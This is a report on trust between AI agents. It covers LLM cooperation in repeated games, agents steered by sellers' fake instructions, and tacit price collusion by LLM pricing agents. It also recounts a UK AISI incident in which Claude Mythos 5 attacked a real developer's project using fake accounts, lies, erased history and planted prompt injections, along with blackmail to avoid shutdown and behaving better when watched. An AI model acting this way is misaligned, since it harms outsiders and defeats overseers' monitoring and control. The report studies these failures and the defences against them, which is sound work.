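*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The standard prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the sale above and ran for ten rounds, and the instructions stated the number of rounds. Across the cooperation games, the models differed most clearly at the end of a game.

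| Model | Early rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost always cooperated in round 1 | 57% cooperated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round. Against a partner that copies its opponent's last move, the most profitable plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a strategic agent. A buyer dealing with such an agent should avoid telling it which job will be the last. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated when it had nothing to gain, which is good for its partner, but incentives can't explain it. Some of its defections were probably retaliation, since its opponents included programs that always cheated.

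Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner cheated (22 per cent of the time) than after its partner played honestly (14 per cent), so a partner had more to gain from cheating it. Such rates are less precise for the most advanced models, which played each combination of game and opponent only once.

A buyer also cannot assume that an agent will behave the same way after its principal changes the model. Over all rounds of the cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time, but its successor, GPT-5 Mini, did so 6 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A translation bureau could switch models overnight without telling its customers.

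Other experiments varied how long the players expected the game to last. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions cooperated more when another round was always possible than when the game had a fixed end. Smaller models behaved the same in both cases, and none of the models worked backwards from the last round. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), the chance of another round ranged from 70 to 95 per cent. For most models, payoffs peaked at about 92.5 per cent, where cooperation was also close to its highest. Beyond that, a longer expected future helped some models and hurt others, although in theory it should only make cooperation easier to sustain.

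Cooperation alone does not show whether an agent is rational. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes models that cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of their moves through round 15, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The paper's first version compared this with a prediction of constant cheating. A corrected version notes that nobody had told the models when the game would end, so cooperation could have been rational. To predict what an agent will do, the buyer needs to know what the agent believes about the future as well as what it wants.

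### Buyers' agents that reward the wrong sellers

Sellers also have less reason to be good if buyers' agents do not choose the better seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which assistant agents ordered meals or building work for customers and service agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each assistant could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay, and was told to meet all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

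GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were capable of choosing well, and came close to the best possible result for customers when the search returned only the three best matches. But every model accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering first as from offering better quality.

Taking the first offer can harm customers when offers differ in quality, as they did in the larger searches. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer from one of them.

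Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions, using invented awards, fake customer reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, and fake instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 resisted most of the tricks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did too, but it was vulnerable to the more forceful fake instructions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The small models also paid more to businesses with false awards or reviews.

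A rational translator that expected to meet such assistants would spend money on faster replies and grander claims before better translations. Sellers' agents can also misjudge incentives, as the LLM merchants did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Better models may fix both problems, but better reasoning also makes it easier for sellers to profit at their customers' expense.

### Sellers that keep prices high together

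The repeated prisoner's dilemma also explains how sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense. If each seller expects a price cut to start a price war, they can all keep their prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. When Reid and colleagues describe software as "colluding", they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent.

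In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the other firm. Prices nonetheless settled well above the competitive level.

How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on the wording of the instructions. The agent earned close to monopoly profits when its instructions repeated that it should not undermine profitability. It set lower prices, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A company could therefore raise the prices its customers pay with an instruction that looks harmless.

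To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Trying to avoid a price war can therefore keep prices up, but it is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Later tests with GPT-5.2, a newer model with stronger reasoning, also produced high prices.

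Competing firms may use different models, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether this restores competition. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds using the cheapest models from four developers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. At the same ratio, a translation priced at $130 under competition would be about $200 under monopoly.

At the monopoly price, each firm earned 0.20 per round. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others held theirs would earn 0.34, but in a lasting price war it would earn only 0.08. By the formula for grim trigger, the price cut is not worthwhile if δ is at least (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. Sustaining the monopoly price therefore requires only slightly more patience than the two parties to the sale needed to stay honest with each other.

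When all four firms used the same model, the share of the extra monopoly profit they captured varied greatly, as the table shows.

| Model used by all four firms | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | None |

GPT-5 Nano lost its profits because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because it competed. Mixing models did not reliably help customers either. Only markets where each firm used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they contained. Lee ran every model with as little reasoning as its developer allowed, so stronger versions might behave differently.

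In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of LLM sellers readily colluded to keep prices high, but collusion broke down more easily when an LLM faced a seller using Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error. Prices in those pairings did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The LLM used its prices to signal cooperation, but the Q-learning program could not interpret the signals.

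*Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that pricing programs are widespread on Amazon, where many compete with one another. Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee, found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Institutional AI* also warns that when customers send an agent to shop for them, platforms and sellers may each learn to exploit the agent's biases without making an agreement.

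Competition law generally treats price coordination as illegal only if sellers agreed to it, so it may not cover sellers whose programs only watched one another's prices. Regulators would also have to decide whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price, and the DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more by undercutting it by a few cents. A rule that punished only the seller that led prices up would miss the ones that gained most.

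## Misaligned and compromised agents

The four grounds for trust put pressure on the business that uses an agent, so they protect a buyer only if the agent does what that business wants. If a translation bureau's agent leaks a document, the bureau pays the damages, attracts the disapproval, loses customers over bad ratings and forfeits its stake, but it still has to be able to control the agent. Similarly, a competition authority can fine a seller for keeping prices high, but it relies on the seller to change what its pricing agent does.

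A strategic agent meets this condition, so penalties on its principal can deter it. The principal of a misaligned agent may want honest work, not get it, and not know that anything is wrong. A compromised agent may follow instructions faithfully, but some of them come from an outsider. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. An agent that obeys every instruction it reads is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but anyone who can put text in front of it can steer it.

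### An attack that nobody ordered

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July 2026 it gave several models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

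According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its usual practice, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI catalogued.

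XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reconstructs the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network obtained software from the code-sharing site GitHub and picked a project there whose developer had no connection to the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts and emails to press the developer to approve it. When another GitHub user pointed out the malicious code, the agent called it an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the code again. The Record reports that it also rewrote the code's history to remove evidence and timed its fake endorsements to look like independent opinions. The developer refused the change, and the agent kept trying until the run reached its length limit.

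Sellers who want to steal are known to use fake endorsers, but here nobody stood to gain. AISI wanted the protected data only as proof of skill within the exercise. As a public body with a reputation to protect, it could have expected legal trouble and public criticism if the attack had succeeded. AISI therefore had good reason to prevent the attack, but none of this affected the agent.

The setting made such behaviour more likely than it would be in a translation job. The agent's task was to break into a network, and some versions of the exercise mistakenly put the intended route off-limits. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with that mistake, the agent tried to attack the route anyway.

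### Replaying the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. An agent that attacks real targets because it thinks they are invented might stop once it learns they are real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access.

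On long tasks, an agent's software periodically condenses the work so far into a summary that the agent continues from. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the agent continue. Separately, they asked the model about the same situation.

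With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A principal would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions, where an agent might follow it more reliably.

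Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the other six models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where their answers indicated that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

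A buyer therefore learns little about how an agent will behave by interviewing it. A translation agent could explain exactly why posting a client's text on a public forum would be a breach, then post the text there an hour later when it got stuck on a clause.

When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the developer was an AI. Many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 also argued circularly that the developer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never require an attack on one. It treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although 2026 was the actual year.

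The errors all supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was unsound. Lack of ability is a weaker explanation, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors. But the researchers had no access to training details, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

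This kind of reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. A monitor that reads in the agent's notes that the target is fictional may report nothing. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

A misaligned agent can have a good record, even a very long one, because nothing has yet tempted it to misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases like the one at AISI. The search found four in which a Claude model had broken into real outside systems, or one in 120 million transcripts. At AISI, Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in about one run in five. The two rates cover different models and tasks, but they also differ because few of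 the 481 million transcripts offered an opportunity for a break-in. Fewer than 2 per cent showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look. The count of four comes from a second search, because an earlier, narrower one had left out some transcripts with internet access.

An agent may also behave better when it suspects someone is watching. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested.

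The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was highest in scenarios where its conduct mattered most, such as resisting shutdown. The blogger Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a model this capable would look aligned whether or not it was, since it has every incentive to. That goes further than the evidence, because an agent, like a person, can behave better under observation without planning to deceive anyone. Either way, the buyer's problem is that an agent's record under observation may not carry over to work that nobody checks.

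A model that suspects its own conduct is being tested tends to behave better, but one that decides the other people are fictional may be more willing to attack them. OpenAI has found statements that people were fictional in 0.76 per cent of its internal use of one model, even though the work was real. At that rate, a translation agent with 1,000 customers would mistake seven or eight of them for part of a simulation.

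Finally, the record may belong to a model that the principal has since replaced, and the two models can behave very differently. In a wider set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. If a bureau moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, its customers would be safer, but its ratings would not reflect the change.

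### Varied tests, outside testers and newer models

An agent's record is more informative if it includes situations where the agent could have misbehaved. Suppose one agent in ten is misaligned, aligned agents never misbehave, and a misaligned agent misbehaves in 60 per cent of the situations where it could, unless it recognises a test. The table shows what a buyer should conclude after seeing no misbehaviour.

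| Evidence | Chance that a misaligned agent would pass | Chance that an agent that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary jobs, with an opportunity in one job out of 500 | 89% | 9% |
| 10 tests with an opportunity, none of them recognised | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10 such tests, each with an even chance of being recognised | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 such tests, all recognised | 100% | 10% |

Ten good tests give far more evidence about an agent than 100 ordinary jobs, even if the agent recognises half of the tests. The third row assumes that the agent recognises or misses each test independently of the others. But an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so the tests have to vary. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 different scenarios and ran each model between 200 and 500 times.

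| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **OpenAI** | | |
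| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last column can change how one interprets a low rate. For example, GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attempt it where an attack was easier.

Anthropic's figures suggest that newer models may behave better. Its models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, and Anthropic also reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests of 2025. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. Both explanations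 could be true, and these experiments cannot separate them.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found before the model's release that it attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate what it would do in reality, because in 89 per cent of runs it wrote that the simulator was making up the results of its commands. Even so, a buyer cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

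Testing by outsiders removes one source of doubt, which is that a developer has an interest in passing its own tests. UK AISI published results that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself, and it has given the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, to review. In a more reassuring result, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues confirmed no signs that four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. But AISI considers such tests much harder than tests of ability, because the tester has to establish what a model will do given the chance, not only what it can do.

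However, an outside test covers a model only as the tester set it up. A translation bureau can later add instructions that no tester has seen, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

### Prompt injection between agents

An agent can pass every test of alignment and still be compromised if it follows an attacker's instructions. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. The agent may then carry it out with whatever access its principal has given it. Conventional programs store instructions separately from data, but a language model receives its principal's instructions, a customer's document and other agents' replies as one stream of text, and has to infer from the content which parts to obey.

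Agents that work together read each other's output, so each can mislead the other. The takeover document could contain a malicious instruction that misleads the translator, and the finished translation could contain one that misleads the buyer's agent, which probably has access to far more of the company's data. If an affected agent includes the instruction in its own messages, it can pass it on to agents that had no contact with the attacker. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) reports that some models that refused a malicious request from a user carried it out when another agent made it.

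Success rates vary with the model, the defences and the number of attempts:

- In August 2025 Anthropic reported 123 tests on an agent that controls a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without its new defences and 11.2 per cent of the time with them.
- Zou and colleagues, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describe a public competition to attack 22 agents. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3 per cent.

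The lower figure understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. A translation agent that accepts documents from anyone lets an attacker make as many attempts as they are willing to pay for.

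Models have become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. But Mythos 5 also attacked strangers more often than any other model in AISI's tests. A buyer who checked only for resistance to prompt injection would have rated it very highly despite those attacks.

A misaligned agent can also compromise other agents. During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to use prompt injection on other developers' coding assistants. Anthropic examined the other eight runs with unsanctioned actions and, according to XenoSpectrum, found that in five of them the agent had tried to plant instructions for AI programs that might review its code. If these attempts had worked, they would have compromised agents whose principals had done nothing wrong and had never dealt with AISI.

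### The Binance theft

An attacker can also take over an agent by taking over the computer of someone who is allowed to use it. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Binance published an incident report on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, give this sequence:

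- **June:** An engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets wants to install an AI coding tool, clicks on a malicious advertisement and downloads a tampered program. Binance replaces the computer and resets his passwords, but the attackers have already learned who his colleagues are.
- **September:** The attackers pose as recruiters and contact another engineer, who is looking for a job. He downloads a coding test that contains malware.
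- **20 October:** From his computer, and with the help of one of Binance's internal AI tools, the attackers gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- **29 October:** With stolen credentials, they run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they take 233 million units of the currency XRP, and then move on to bitcoin and others.

The attackers controlled an engineer's computer, so their requests to the AI tool could have looked like a colleague's. They may not have had to deceive the tool, and even a perfectly aligned one might have helped them.

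Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Landymore's headline blames employees for "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from a plain description. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing was that the victim had AI, and that no other step required a model. The attackers relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad.

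Segal's account fits the sequence of events best. The engineer in June was looking for an AI tool, but a malicious advertisement for any other program could have tricked him in the same way. The internal tool played a part in one step, nine days before the money moved. It was essential only if the attackers had no other way to reach those two developers, and a second fake interview might have worked. The size of the loss is a poor measure of the danger from the tool. But the case shows that an attacker who gets into a company can use the company's agents, and that agents with wide access are more useful to an attacker.

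### Who still feels the pressure

When an agent is misaligned or compromised, each of the four grounds still constrains its principal to some extent, but few of them constrain the agent itself or an outsider who steers it.

| Ground | Principal | Misaligned agent | Compromised agent and its attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Pays for leaks it never wanted, so it has a reason to test and secure its agent | Has no reason to care about a lawsuit | The attacker has signed nothing |
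| Norm | Faces disapproval if people can identify it | May know the norm and break it | The agent may refuse a plainly improper request |
| Reputation | Loses business after a known failure | Can act under other names | The record describes the agent before the takeover |
| Assumed rationality | Spends on care while this costs less than the expected loss | May plan well towards the wrong goal | The attacker compares the loot with the risk of capture |

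A **contract** can only motivate a principal to take precautions that are available to it. Suppose a translation bureau's misaligned agent leaks one document in 100, and the best available testing would cut this to one in 250 for $60 per job. If the bureau must pay $20,000 for each leak, testing saves it 0.6% × $20,000 = $120 per job, so it pays for the tests. The remaining leaks still cost it $80 per job on average. Doubling the damages would not reduce the leak rate, because no better testing is available, though it might lead the bureau to turn down the most sensitive documents.

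Compensation does not depend on the agent's motives. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance promised to cover all losses from its own funds, and the promise was credible because Binance had the money. Customers therefore did not need to know whether a thief, a tool or a careless engineer had caused the losses.

**Norms** seem the most likely of these grounds to influence a misaligned agent directly, because a language model learns them from human writing. But in the replays, Mythos 5 could state that an attack was wrong while continuing it. Human norms did protect the project. A stranger on GitHub read the code and raised the alarm, and the developer did not let a show of popular support override the warning. Norms may also help an agent resist takeover, but only if the request looks improper, and the requests at Binance may have looked like ordinary work.

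Bad publicity did not stop Mythos 5 during the run, when it was using fake accounts, but it may have had a slower effect on the organisations whose names were known. AISI no longer leaves internet access on for such tests, and Anthropic investigated the incident and has since released models that attacked less in AISI's simulations. **Reputation** may therefore improve agents from one model to the next even if it has no effect on an agent while it is working. The buyer of a translation has less direct influence. The bureau can change its agent's instructions or choose another model, but usually only the developer can retrain the model, and one small customer's complaint is unlikely to make it do so.

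**Assumed rationality** is misleading about a misaligned agent because the agent may plan well without caring about penalties. Mythos 5 planned over many steps, anticipated objections and covered its tracks. A buyer might take this behaviour as a sign that the agent would respond sensibly to a penalty, but it doesn't show that the agent would care about one.

The attacker behind a compromised agent may be entirely rational and still find the attack worthwhile. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which left the thieves with roughly $3.4 billion from five months of work. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. If the FBI is right, no court is likely to reach the people responsible. A stake does not deter such an attacker either, because the translator forfeits it. The stake could even attract an attacker.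 A rival bureau that secretly took over the translator's agent would get the document, and the translator would lose both its stake and its reputation.

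## Verification, limits on exposure, and combining several grounds

Unlike penalties, some safeguards work whatever the agent, its principal or an attacker wants. Some give the buyer evidence to check, such as proof of which program is running. Others limit what the agent can do and see. A translator that never sees the name of the takeover target cannot reveal it, even if the translator is misaligned or an attacker controls it.

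### Six ways for agents to establish trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the mechanisms in agent protocols into six types. The last column of the table relates each type to the four grounds.

| Type | Example in the translation job | Relation to the four grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Brief: a signed credential | A translators' association certifies the bureau | Can support a contract, a norm or a reputation |
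| Claim: the agent's description of itself | A directory entry offers "confidential legal translation" | Gives no ground for trust by itself |
| Proof: evidence the buyer can verify | A chip confirms which program is running | Separate from all four |
| Stake: money at risk | The bureau leaves a deposit | Relies on assumed rationality |
| Reputation: feedback from others | Past customers rate the bureau | The same as reputation |
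| Constraint: technical limits | The translator runs on a machine with no outgoing connection | Separate from all four |

Contracts and norms have no separate row in the table. Hu and Rong bring in the law indirectly, by recommending that agents doing high-stakes work be traceable to a legal entity.

Claims are the weakest type. In Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, each agent publishes a card listing its skills, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nobody vouches for what is on it. An LLM agent may also overstate its abilities by mistake. A brief is better because it carries another party's signature, which the agent cannot forge. But its value depends on the issuer, and it can go out of date, for example if the bureau was certified in March and switched to a different model in June.

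### Who sent a message and what code ran

The sender signs a message digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the message came from a holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The buyer can use the signature to confirm that a translation came from the agent it hired, but not that the agent did honest work. The buyer must also trust the bureau to keep its key safe. The thieves at Binance used stolen credentials to reach the exchange's signing service, so a valid signature was no protection.

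Websites use certificates that link a public key to a domain name. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, object that such a certificate does not identify who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who took over the operator's systems could not pretend that the agent came from a different developer. InterSAGE is still a design, and they have left performance tests for later papers.

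The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has received several proposals on agent identity. According to one draft framework, current protocols cannot establish which agent acted or whether it had permission. Another draft, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), would make "verified" agents eligible for financial transactions. An organisation could qualify by showing that it controls a domain name. A thief can buy a domain name for a few dollars, so this kind of verification should not persuade a buyer to hand over anything valuable.

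Attestation provides evidence about the program itself:

1. The bureau loads its translation program into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside.
2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version that an auditor has examined.
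4. If the two match, the buyer encrypts the document so that only this program on this chip can open it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends such a check before an agent hands over sensitive data. The check could protect the takeover terms even from a dishonest bureau, if the program can send text only to the buyer. If the program uses a language model hosted elsewhere, the document leaves the protected area, and the buyer needs an attestation from that host too.

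The buyer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and the auditor. Hu and Rong warn that attackers may tamper with hardware before delivery or infer protected data from side channels, such as variations in timing or power use. A bureau that keeps the machine in its own office can attempt such attacks more easily because it has physical access.

Attestation also has a particular weakness with LLM agents, because an auditor can confirm which model is running but cannot predict from its code and weights how it will behave in every situation. Claude Mythos 5 would have passed an attestation check while attacking a stranger's software project. A hidden instruction in a document can also change what an agent does without changing the program or its fingerprint.

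### Whether a computation was correct

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated program produced a given result, without revealing the private data used. A bureau could use one to show that it had run the expensive model it advertised and not a cheaper one. The buyer needs to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the bureau. The proof would not show that the translation was good, because a program can run as intended and still mistranslate a clause. As Hu and Rong put it, proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment". An agent can prove that it correctly carried out a harmful plan, or prove only the actions that make it look good.

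Such a proof also does not show that the document stayed confidential. If the bureau can read the document, it can copy it before the computation begins, and the proof will still be valid. Homomorphic encryption could prevent this by letting the program work on encrypted text that the bureau cannot read, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that it requires much more computing.

Having several agents repeat the work, as in Harz and Boman's procedure, suits arithmetic better than translation, because two good translations may differ. Translations that agree can also be wrong, since translators built on the same model may misread a clause in the same way. Hiring more translators also raises the risk of a leak. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the document, the chance of at least one leak among three is about 3 per cent.

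Few buyers can use these methods yet. ERC-8004's registry for such checks is not yet in use on the main networks, and *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of the wider field, finds mostly proposals and prototypes.

### How much can go wrong

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do without establishing anything about its character. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example from MolTrust, a company that sells trust services for agents. A bank authorises a shopping agent to place orders but not to use the shop's administrative pages. The agent may act at most 20 times an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and cannot pass its authority to another agent. Each transaction is capped, and the authorisation expires after three months.

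A ceiling on each transaction can still allow a large total. With a ceiling of $200, this agent could spend $48,000 a day over 20 × 12 = 240 transactions. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend a limit on cumulative resource use.

Permissions should shrink as work passes from one agent to another. If the bureau hires a second agent to translate a table from a document, that agent should receive only the table. Zou and colleagues propose writing such limits into signed credentials so that an operator cannot later widen them by mistake.

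Spending limits are easier to enforce than limits on information. A bank can block an agent's next payment, but the buyer cannot take back a document after sending it, and so has to limit the information beforehand.

The buyer must trust whoever sets and enforces the limits, and an agent can still do harm within them. For example, a compromised translator that is only allowed to send text to its client could hide a malicious instruction in the translation.

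### Three positions on trusting machines

*The Agent Economy* argues that trust between machines must rest on cryptography because nobody can shame or jail an agent. Buyers would rely on facts a computer can check, such as whether a particular agent signed a message and completed a task as specified. A smart contract would serve as agreement, escrow and court. *AgentCity* (2026) similarly considers identity, reputation and the law inadequate for agents that may be anonymous, short-lived or spread across several countries.

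This approach lets strangers trade without a shared history or legal system. But it excludes, or leaves unprotected, work that a computer cannot check, and proofs can be slow and take a lot of computation. Its supporters also use reputation. *The Agent Economy* would let agents pledge their reputation as collateral, and *AgentCity* excludes agents whose reputation falls too low. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that making a reputation system practical often means appointing trusted authorities, which the cryptographic approach was supposed to avoid.

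Dignum and Dignum hold that agents still need norms, institutions and reputation. They argue that a norm's importance becomes clear when someone breaks it for a good reason. Most drivers keep to the speed limit, but people accept that someone may speed to get a partner in labour to hospital. Fixed constraints cannot make such exceptions. In the translation job, an agent might notice that the delivery address belongs to someone outside the buyer's company. It should hold the file back and ask, even if it misses a deadline, while a program that only carried out its instructions would deliver the file.

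This approach requires work to build and maintain shared rules and records, which strategic agents can exploit. Dignum and Dignum also acknowledge that models have trouble learning when a violation is acceptable, because violations are rare and varied, and that training data comes mainly from Western societies. They add that most current agents keep no memory of how a counterparty behaved before. Such an agent could not use its own experience to avoid a translator that had cheated it.

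Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown counterparty as potentially hostile. They argue that evidence from behaviour takes many interactions to collect and is easy for an adversary to manipulate. Under this assumption, they say, an organisation can restrict its agent to narrow tasks and a few tools, which makes the agent less useful, or give it more freedom and adopt voluntary standards that help agents verify one another. The second option depends on infrastructure that is still immature. For example, agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a widely trusted service that gives website owners free certificates.

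Suspicion also has a price when the stranger is honest, because the buyer pays for unnecessary checks or loses a good deal.

These positions conflict less in a particular job than in general. In the translation job, escrow can protect the $200, but the quality of the text depends on the translator's judgment and on someone able to assess it. The buyer should still follow Reid and colleagues when deciding what to disclose, because a leak cannot be undone and the buyer cannot rule out a hostile translator beforehand.

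### Layers that fail together

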